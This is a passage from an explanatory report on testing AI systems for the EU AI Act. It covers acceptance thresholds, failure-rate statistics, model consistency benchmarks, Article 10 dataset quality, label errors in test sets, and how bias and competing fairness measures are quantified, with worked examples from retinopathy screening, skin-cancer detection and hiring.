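Choosing a pass mark means deciding which errors matter most, and that depends on how the system is used. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for a tool that supports medical diagnosis. It concludes that general standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector.

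One proposal has two layers. A general standard would define families of tests and the records a provider must keep, and a sector profile would add limits. For a clinical system that sorts patients by urgency, the profile could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated levels of disease in the population. A rail profile could use the same tests with quite different limits.

The general layer can require a lot even without limits. Many AI systems can give different outputs to the same input, so a second laboratory will not always reproduce the first one's results exactly. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. Testers first fix the software versions and the random seed, the number that starts the system's random choices, and take a baseline measurement. They then vary the conditions to reflect real use and report how much the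 results change. A standard could also require a confidence interval with every safety-relevant figure, and a packaged test environment so that outsiders can rerun the tests.

Some older sector standards set a numerical pass mark. ISO 15197:2013, for example, applies the same accuracy limit to every manufacturer of home blood glucose meters that claims conformity. At least 95 per cent of a meter's readings must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the laboratory value when glucose is below 100 milligrams per decilitre, and within 15 per cent at higher levels.

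Many of the uses in Annex III have no such tradition. For example, there is no accepted maximum for the share of qualified applicants that a CV-sorting program may reject. The provider therefore chooses its own acceptance criterion, a testable limit fixed before evaluation. An assessor can check whether the system meets that limit but has no outside figure for judging whether the limit is too lax. *Lost in Vagueness* adds that the planned European standards lack even the range of technical options that the Commission requested, which would let providers choose according to a system's purpose.

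Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, with few users at first and close monitoring for early signs of harm. This works better for some systems than for others. A waterworks can run the chlorine program alongside its old procedure for a year without acting on the program's estimates. But an employer who tries out a CV program on real vacancies may never learn which good candidates it rejected.

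Two layers also need two kinds of supervisor. A requirement will go unchecked if a health authority and a digital authority each assume that the other has checked it.

### A trial with limits set in advance

Medical researchers have long set limits before a test, and in 2018 Abràmoff and colleagues published a well-known example with AI. Their system, IDx-DR, looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was autonomous, meaning it gave a result without a doctor interpreting the images.

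The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. After a short training course, clinic staff photographed the patients' eyes, and the system analysed the photographs for more than mild retinopathy. A specialist reading centre separately made the reference diagnosis from more detailed images. The team had decided beforehand that sensitivity must exceed 85 per cent and specificity must exceed 82.5 per cent.

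Complete results came from 819 people, of whom 198 had the disease. The system's sensitivity was 87.2 per cent, meaning it missed about 25 of the 198, and its specificity was 90.7 per cent. These results were high enough to pass, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018.

Whether a system passes can also depend on whether the limit applies to the measured value or to the bottom of its confidence interval. In the published figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The measured value was above 85 per cent, but the data do not rule out a true value slightly below it. To claim "at least 85 per cent" with confidence, a provider would need the bottom of the interval to reach 85 per cent, which would take a better system or more patients.

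The system also returned no result for about 4 per cent of people because their images were not good enough. The trial reported these people under a separate measure, so they did not lower the sensitivity, but a clinic would still have to send them elsewhere.

A patient also can't judge from sensitivity and specificity alone how seriously to take a positive result. About a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease, and at that rate roughly three in four positive results are correct. In a population where only 5 per cent have it, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity is correct in only about one in three positive results, because most of them come from healthy people. A clinical profile would therefore have to state the disease prevalence for which its limits hold.

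### How many tests a claim needs

The trial had failures to count, but a provider whose system passes every test has to ask how high the real failure rate could still be.

Suppose the system fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from those it will receive in use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the test finds none, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because a higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

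If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. The exact figure is 0.994 per cent, just enough to support the claim "below 1 per cent". A single failure would raise the bound by more than half.

| Independent tests | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |
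| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Few organisations can run that many realistic tests, so for very rare failures they need other evidence, such as a formal proof or a demonstration that a backup limits the damage.

Small failure rates also add up when a task has many steps. An AI agent that books a business trip might need to get 20 steps in a row right. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). For the whole task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time. Showing that for one kind of step would take about 6,000 tests without a failure.

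### When the tests are not independent or representative

The program produces an estimate every ten minutes, so the waterworks could collect 300 clean ones in a little over two days. These would not support the claim "below 1 per cent", because they would all share the same weather, water and recently cleaned sensors. If the first estimate is right, the rest probably are too.

In an extreme case, testers write 30 questions and make ten versions of each, and all ten versions of a question always succeed or fail together. The testers then have 300 results but only 30 independent tests, so the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

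Unrepresentative tests can mislead even when they are independent. Suppose the chlorine program fails on 0.2 per cent of estimates on ordinary days and 10 per cent on stormy days, and one day in ten is stormy. Its overall failure rate is then 1.18 per cent. If the provider draws 300 tests at random from ordinary days only, the program has about a 55 per cent chance of passing them all, which would appear to support the false claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent.

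Sampling randomly from the whole year corrects the overall figure, but a separate claim about storms needs its own 300 failure-free tests on stormy days. Likewise, when error rates differ between groups of people, a claim about one group needs 300 failure-free tests on that group.

Once developers have used a test set to find and repair failures, they can't reuse it to measure reliability, just as they can't after tuning on it. If they fix four failures out of 300, they need new inputs before they can use the 3/n rule, because a rerun without failures on the old inputs shows only that the fixes worked on those four.

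Finally, a test result describes the version tested, and Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many updates need no new conformity assessment under the AI Act. They describe an FDA approach for AI in medical devices in which the manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective.

### One average score against consistent success

Testers can put the same question to a language model many times, which makes it easy to measure the gap between an average and a dependable result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. In each family, at least three of four people had solved the original task without tools, typically in about a minute.

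Each model answered every task six times. From the answers, the Google researchers calculated the usual score, the chance that a single try is correct, and a much stricter one, the chance that 16 tries are all correct, four on each variant in a family. A model that gets a task right five times out of six scores 83 per cent on it by the usual measure, but the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is one in three.

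The table compares the two scores for five of the models. The last column is the strict score calculated as if every try were independent and had the model's average success rate.

| Model | Single try correct | All 16 tries correct | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
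| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on single tries and by more than 29 points on the strict score. A buyer who saw only the single-try averages might think the two models were nearly interchangeable.

The models did much better than the calculation that assumed independent failures, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly and get others right every time. On average, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six tries, and half from tasks where its answers varied. Taking the majority answer from several runs can help with the second kind of task but not the first.

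Variants of a task behave differently from repeats. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, and most task families with a failure had just one problem variant. A tester with a limited budget therefore learns more from trying new variants than from repeating a question the model has already answered.

Different models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. This matters for the backups that Article 15 mentions, because a provider that uses a second company's model to check the first cannot simply multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

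The absolute scores are weak evidence of how models perform in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the exam over-represents tasks that models find hard. People got 90.8 per cent of the original tasks right on one attempt, but nobody measured their consistency over 16 attempts. Comparing the models' two scores is more informative, since both come from the same answers.

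The results also depended on conditions that an average does not show. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 63.1 per cent at low reasoning effort and 80.5 per cent at high effort. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. At high effort, the model scored 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 69.9 per cent on visual ones. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points, whereas the retinopathy trial excluded people without a result from its sensitivity figure.

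A company that wants a model to read photographed meters would learn little from a reported accuracy of 95.6 per cent. It needs the model's score on photographs like its own, at the reasoning effort it will pay for, with refusals counted according to how they would affect its staff. If each job involves 16 readings and one error spoils the job, the company also needs to know the share of jobs with no errors.

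## When is data good enough?

The figures in a test report depend on the examples a system learned from and the ones its developers tested it on. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act requires both sets of data to meet criteria such as "relevant" and "complete", but it gives no numerical thresholds. International standards offer ways to measure some of these qualities and leave the passing level to the provider.

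Suppose a company sells a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs of moles. General practitioners would use it to decide which patients should see a dermatologist. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect such a program to count as high-risk.

### Article 10, clause by clause

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires a provider's data practices to suit the system's intended purpose and cover eight subjects.

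| Point | Subject | Example for the skin-cancer program |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Whether to use the whole photograph or only the area around the mole |
| (b) | Collection and origin, and the original purpose of personal data | Photographs that doctors took for treatment, not for research |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating | Who marks an image as cancer, and on what evidence |
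| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether "harmless" means a negative biopsy or only that nobody ordered one |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability of the data needed | Whether enough confirmed cancers exist for each skin type |
| (f), (g) | Possible biases, and measures against them | Fewer and poorer photographs of dark skin |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to close them | A plan to collect images from more clinics |

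Point (d) is easy to underrate. If a hospital recorded a mole as harmless whenever the patient never came back, the label would partly reflect who keeps appointments. A model trained on those labels would learn some of that pattern, and checking for typing errors would not reveal the problem.

Paragraph 3 requires that, in view of the system's intended purpose, the data be relevant and "sufficiently representative", as well as complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". On the plain wording, "sufficiently" sets a threshold that depends on the use, and a provider whose data fall below it has not complied, however hard it looked for more. "To the best extent possible" concerns effort, and it softens only the requirements on completeness and errors. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither qualifier and required data to be free of errors, which hardly any large dataset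 is. The Commission's short summary above the article still omits both qualifiers, with a note that such summaries are not binding.

The Act does not specify how much effort is enough. Suppose a second pathologist charges 50 euros to check each label. Checking 1,000 test images would cost 50,000 euros, which a maker of medical software can probably afford, but checking a million training images would cost 50 million. A court might well find that only the first is possible.

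The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on. A provider may meet the criteria with a single dataset or a combination, so images from three hospitals can be representative together even if no hospital's images are representative alone. But having plenty of images of dark skin in the training set probably doesn't excuse having hardly any in the test set, because training images can't show how often the finished system fails.

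Paragraph 4 says datasets must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. For example, a dermatology clinic with a special camera and worried patients produces different photographs from a village practice where the doctor uses a phone. For systems that involve no model training, such as programs of hand-written rules, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to test data.

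### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

ISO and IEC published a five-part series on data quality for machine learning in 2024 and 2025. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) summarises the parts.

| Part | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples | The concepts that the other parts use |
| 2 | Measures | A list of data quality characteristics, measures for them and guidance on reporting |
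| 3 | Management | Requirements for running and improving a data quality process, without detailed methods or metrics |
| 4 | Process framework | Common steps for acquiring, preparing, labelling and using data |
| 5 | Governance framework | Guidance for the board or other body that oversees this work |

The same report defines data quality as the degree to which data satisfy stated and implied needs under specified conditions. By this definition, whether a dataset is good depends on its use. Photographs that are excellent for teaching medical students may be useless for testing a program that will receive only blurred phone pictures.

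Part 2 is the closest to Article 10. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), its final draft, sorts 23 characteristics into four groups:

- **Inherent in the data:** accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness.
- **Partly inherent, partly dependent on the computer system:** accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability and understandability.
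- **Dependent on the computer system:** availability, portability and recoverability.
- **Additional:** auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness.

The first three groups come from an older standard for data in general. The fourth is new and includes relevance and representativeness, two of the four properties that Article 10(3) requires.

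An organisation using part 2 selects the characteristics that matter for its purpose and sets acceptance criteria, which can be numbers or descriptions. A provider could therefore select completeness and leave out representativeness, although Article 10 requires both. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition, records that CEN adopted the text without changes in May 2025. But the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, so following it gives no legal presumption of conformity so far.

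### How to measure the main properties

Most of the measures in part 2 are ratios, X = A/B, where B is the number of elements a requirement applies to and A is the number of those that meet it. The table adds measures from other sources where a simple ratio doesn't fit.

| Property | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Values exist for all expected fields and cases | Filled cells ÷ all cells, or records without a gap ÷ all records |
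| Label accuracy | Labels match the truth | Correct labels ÷ labels checked |
| Balance | Categories or groups are of similar size | Closeness to an equal split |
| Representativeness | The data match the target population | Distance between shares in the dataset and in the population |
| Similarity | A dataset resembles a reference dataset, or its own items resemble one another | For a reference dataset, the overlap of the two distributions |
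| Currentness | The data are of the right age | Records within the allowed age ÷ all records |

A dataset's completeness score can depend on whether the assessor counts filled cells or complete records. If one field out of 40 is empty in every record, 97.5 per cent of the cells are filled but no record is complete.

In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) found that organisations rarely use these measures because the standards do not explain how to decide whether an element meets the requirement. They wrote software for 20 measures and then deliberately damaged some data. The software learns what good data look like from a separate, clean reference set.

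A check of syntactic accuracy tests whether each value is permissible, so it would catch the misspelling "melnoma" but miss a cancer labelled "harmless". Catching the second error requires checking semantic accuracy, which is whether each value is true. Jung and colleagues tested both measures on 1,000 rows of hospital data by replacing half of the values in the affected text columns with others from the same column. The syntactic score fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the semantic score, for which a language model judged each value in the context of its record, fell by 0.57.

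In another test, Jung and colleagues used 745,380 synthetic patient records and a model that predicts which patients will fall. When they damaged half of the cells in the affected columns, the chance that the model ranked a patient who fell as higher risk than one who didn't dropped from 88 to 78 per cent. They damaged only the test records, so the result shows how bad data harms a finished system but not what the same errors would do in training. Several measures of data quality fell along with the model's performance. Others didn't help, such as the share of complete records, which was zero before and after the damage because every record already had a gap.

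To score a dataset's currentness, someone who knows the field must set an age limit, and software can then count the items that meet it. If dermatologists decide that photographs more than five years old no longer resemble those from current cameras, and 900 of a dataset's 1,000 photographs are newer than that, the score is 0.9.

Representativeness is even harder to assess. Part 2 has a "representativeness ratio", but Jung and colleagues class it as impossible to automate because it requires expert judgement. Specialists in several fields have developed their own approaches. For surveys, *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share in the sample (p) and in the population (q): ½ Σ|p − q|. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the sample and population have no group in common.

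*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes representativeness from completeness. Data are representative if developers sampled them according to the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs, which statistical goodness-of-fit tests can check. Data are complete if they cover the whole range of conditions in which the system will operate. In a database, by contrast, a table with no empty cells is complete even if it has no row for night flights.

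### The skin-cancer test set

The company's test set has 1,000 images, and 60 of them (6 per cent) show dark skin. In the target population, the patients the company wants to draw conclusions about, 20 per cent have dark skin. Every field has a value, and a biopsy confirmed every label, so both completeness and label accuracy are 100 per cent.

The total variation distance is ½ (0.14 + 0.14) = 0.14. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of facial expression datasets, uses a related measure, the Renkonen index, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group. Here it gives 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86, which is one minus the distance. The set scores 86 per cent similarity with less than a third of the dark-skin images it should have, because groups that make up a small part of the population have little effect on either score.

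A goodness-of-fit test is stricter. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 images of dark skin, so the chi-squared statistic is (60 − 200)²/200 + (940 − 800)²/800 = 122.5. The statistic exceeds 3.84 in only one random sample in twenty, so chance cannot plausibly explain the shortfall. But passing the test can mean very little. A set of ten images with one of dark skin would pass, since a random draw of ten contains one or none more than a third of the time.

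The 60 images include 12 cancers, and the program finds 9 of them, a sensitivity of 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 91 per cent, calculated by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. The test set is too small to show whether the program misses more than half of the cancers in dark skin or fewer than one in ten.

The overall figure can hide this. Suppose the program finds 174 of the 188 cancers in the other 940 images. It has then found 183 of 200 cancers overall, or 91.5 per cent, with an interval of about 87 to 95 per cent. The company could weight the result for dark skin by its share of cancers in the target population. If that share is a fifth, the overall sensitivity falls to about 89 per cent. This makes the average fairer, but it adds no cancers to the 12, so the interval for dark skin stays as wide as before.

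Even a test set that matched the population exactly would have too few cancers on dark skin to measure the hit rate precisely. With 200 images of dark skin, 40 cancers and the same hit rate, the interval would still run from about 60 to 86 per cent. Narrowing it to about 5 points either way would require about 290 cancers. If one image in five shows a cancer, that means about 1,450 images of dark skin, more than the whole test set. *Metric Hub* (2026), which collects measures for medical data, sensibly counts dataset size as part of representativeness, but its measure is the total number of records. The precision of this hit rate depends instead on the number of cancers on dark skin, which is 12 in the current test set.

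A provider that wants to know how well its program works on a small group therefore has to collect more data from that group than its share of the population, then weight the average to correct for this. The resulting set is more balanced but less representative. A set split equally between light and dark skin would be only 70 per cent similar to the target population, but much better for testing whether the program works on dark skin.

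The same conflict arises over how many cancers to include. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reports it could be nearly 99.8 per cent accurate. At that rate, 1,000 representative images would contain two cancers. Testers therefore add more, which does not distort the measured sensitivity as long as the added cancers are typical.

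Doctors biopsy moles that look suspicious, so a data set in which every mole had a biopsy leaves out the plainly harmless ones that general practitioners commonly see. To test the program on the kinds of patients it will be used on, the company would have to accept less certain labels for some images, perhaps diagnoses on which two dermatologists agree.

The company can't leave out the group figure just because the overall one is good. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the technical documentation required by the Act must state expected accuracy both overall and for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. An honest entry for dark skin would be "75 per cent, based on 12 cancers", with the interval. Whether the data are "sufficiently representative" is a legal question, but the company probably couldn't support a claim of, say, 85 per cent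 for this group.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Most test sets have worse labels than the one in the example. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the classic study, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged items for which a trained model predicted a different label with high confidence. People hired online then reviewed the flagged items and found that about half of the labels were wrong.

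On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for a decade to compare models, at least 2,916 of 50,000 images were mislabelled, or about 6 per cent. These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed all the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

Later checks of tests for language models found similar or higher rates. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts review questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the exam's questions contained an error, and in virology they found errors in 57 per cent of the questions they reviewed. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last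 Exam, a much harder test written by specialists. A further review for the exam's makers put the disagreement in chemistry, biology and health at about 18 per cent. The gap between the two estimates suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error when experts disagree.

If 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores about 94 per cent, so a provider cannot use that test set to show that its system reaches 95 per cent. In a small group, one wrong label can change the result by several percentage points. If one of the three "missed" cancers in dark skin was actually a harmless mole, the program found 9 of 11 cancers rather than 9 of 12, and its sensitivity rises from 75 to 82 per cent.

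Providers could get better labels for their money by having a second expert check every label in the test set, but only a random sample of the training set to estimate its error rate. That also seems a fair reading of "to the best extent possible", since an error in the test set distorts the evidence of how well the system performs.

### The European draft, prEN 18284

The standard meant to support Article 10 is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. According to its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will set requirements for creating and managing datasets and define metrics and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are almost exactly the terms used in Article 10(3).

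*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group that writes it. After dataset governance, the draft dealt separately with raw data and with annotations, the labels that people or programs add. This separation makes sense for the skin-cancer program, because a sharp photograph can be labelled with the wrong diagnosis. Later clauses covered the release, maintenance, retirement and use of datasets in AI.

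The last of these clauses was to cover in particular the "semantic independence" of test data. Two photographs of the same mole, taken a minute apart, are different files with the same content. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the program may score well because it has memorized the mole. A search for identical files would miss the pair, so developers would have to split the data by patient.

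The project began in September 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, which lists prEN 18284 only as its planned number. It was still in development in October 2026. Davenport asked in 2025 for more input on dataset governance and measures of bias, which suggests that the group had no settled practice to write down. Meanwhile, providers can turn to national guidance such as QUAIDAL, a catalogue published by the German security agency BSI. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it turns relevance, accuracy and completeness into concrete modules for action.

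### Training data that the provider cannot see

So far the company has had access to all its data. Suppose instead that it adapts a general-purpose model using 20,000 images of moles. It can examine those images and its test set, but not the billions of texts and pictures the developer used to train the original model.

Article 10(1) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system that involves model training to be developed from datasets that meet the criteria "whenever such data sets are used". It does not settle whether this covers the original training data when a company builds its system on another developer's model. A strict reading would include those data, because the system would not exist without them, but then almost nobody could lawfully build a high-risk system on such a model. A narrower reading covers only the datasets that the company itself used. A company that adapted the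 model with written instructions alone might then have to meet the criteria only for its test data, as under paragraph 6. This reading is workable, but it leaves by far the largest dataset outside the criteria.

The Act does entitle the company to some information. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models documentation covering the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated, though they may protect trade secrets. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small company may have trouble getting a large AI developer to agree to much.

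Developers must also publish a summary of the content used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In the Commission's template, developers describe the main kinds of source: public datasets, licensed data, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, they list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small firms. They give the amount of data only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words).

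The summary can help a publisher find out whether a developer scraped its site. It is of little use for Article 10(3) because the template does not require error rates, label checks or the share of each group of people in the data. The skin-cancer company might learn that the training data included a particular public image collection, but not how many pictures of dark skin the developer kept or whether their captions were right.

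The template asks for the date when the developer last acquired training data. Photographs taken after that date cannot be in the original training set, whereas the images in any public test set may well be. The company could therefore test the model on new photographs, or on images that have never left a hospital, to show the independence that the European draft is meant to require. It would need to repeat this when the developer releases a new version.

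Testing can also make up for some of what the company doesn't know about the training data. If the program finds 280 of 300 cancers in dark skin, in new photographs from ordinary practices, it matters less how it learned to find them. But a test reveals only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. The company could look through its own training data, notice that there were no images of moles under fingernails, and test the program on them, but it has to guess where the gaps are in someone else's data.

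An outside assessor may face the same limit. The German engineering association VDE notes that notified bodies, which assess some high-risk systems, may require access to training, validation and testing datasets. The company can provide its 20,000 images and its test set, but only the developer's documents for the rest of the data.

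## How is bias to be measured and reduced?

A dataset can match its population closely and still record unfair decisions. If a supermarket chain's managers passed over good applicants from one ethnic group for years, a hiring program trained on a complete file of those decisions would learn to do the same. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore lists bias separately among the subjects that a provider's data practices must cover. However, "bias" has several meanings, and the same program can be biased by one common measure and not by another.

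### Kinds of bias

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), also known as TR 24027, defines bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. By this definition, a hiring program needs bias to work, because without it every applicant would get the same label. Bias is unwanted only when the system's objectives do not include it.

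| Kind | Meaning | Example in a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias | An estimate is off by a consistent amount | The program puts every applicant's chance of success 5 points too high |
| Data bias | Properties of the data make the system work better or worse for some groups | Few past applicants had foreign diplomas, so the program judges such diplomas badly |
| Human cognitive bias | People process information in a skewed way | A recruiter labels graduates of her own university as "strong" |
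| Unlawful discrimination | A law forbids the difference in treatment or in its effects | The program rejects applicants who are pregnant |

Statistical bias can be harmless, as when adding 5 points to everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Discrimination can be unlawful even without statistical error. A program might predict quite accurately which applicants will take parental leave, but an EU employer who rejected them for that reason would still break the law.

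TR 24027 does not define fairness, on the grounds that ideas of it vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. It does give examples of how bias differs from unfairness. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can still be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is free of bias, but qualified candidates would call it unfair.

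NIST's guide, SP 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), adds systemic bias, which comes from the way institutions work and does not require anyone in them to be prejudiced. In an example from TR 24027 that fits this description, a CV program that favours years of continuous service disadvantages people who stopped work to care for someone. Schwartz and colleagues argue that developers who look only for computational faults miss much of the problem.

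Under EU law, an employer discriminates directly by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and indirectly by applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without an adequate justification. The continuous-service rule could be indirect discrimination, because most carers are women. The nearest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

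Bias that an engineer adds to help a group can also be illegal. TR 24027's examples of positive effects include a hiring system that favours one gender to make up for that gender's past underrepresentation. In the *Kalanke* case of 1995, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. Two years later, it accepted a similar rule that let employers consider a candidate's individual circumstances.

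Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, not for every systematic difference. It puts special weight on cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if the chain hires only people whom the program selected, the next version will learn only from their careers. Point (g) then requires "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases that providers find. Neither point specifies a measure of bias or sets a limit on it.

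### One hiring program, four measures

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the chain. In group A, 500 are qualified, and in group B, 300 are. In both groups, the program selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified but selected | 50 | 70 |
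| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 630 |

The four best-known fairness measures each require a different rate to be equal in the two groups.

| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: selected ÷ all applicants | 45% | 31% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% | Yes |
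| Equalised odds | True positive rate, and false positive rate: unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Precision: qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 89% | 77% | No |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group, so the provider can say that the program treats similar applicants the same way. A campaigner for group B can point out that people in group B are selected far less often. A store manager will notice that nearly a quarter of the people selected from group B turn out to be unqualified, compared with a ninth of those from group A, and may come to distrust applicants from group B.

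The ratio of the selection rates is 31 ÷ 45, or 0.69. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is not automatically illegal. The National Law Review explains that the Guidelines then require the employer to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools uses the same kind of ratio but sets no minimum.

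The rule's legal basis is now uncertain. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines' framework conflicts with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and the federal personnel office removed its references to them effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its own part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the Guidelines would not change. Former officials replied that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

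All the measures except demographic parity also depend on knowing who is really qualified. Suppose past managers undervalued group B, and 100 of its 700 "unqualified" applicants could do the job well. If the program selects 10 of these 100, the same rate as for others labelled unqualified, it has selected 250 of the 400 truly qualified applicants in group B. The true positive rate is then 62.5 per cent in group B and 80 per cent in group A, but a test that uses the managers' labels still shows perfect equalised odds.

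### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a risk score for each defendant. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, a property known as calibration. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the argument to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in school and job testing proposed competing definitions of a fair test and proved that no test could satisfy all of them at once.

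Chouldechova (2017) proved one version for yes-or-no predictions. If p is the share of qualified people in a group (its base rate), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then:

precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Equalised odds means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are the same in both groups. If the share of people who are qualified differs between the groups, precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) must differ too. The only useful exception is a program that selects no unqualified people, since its precision is 100 per cent in every group.

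Demographic parity has the same problem. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If equalised odds holds and base rates differ, selection rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the program selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

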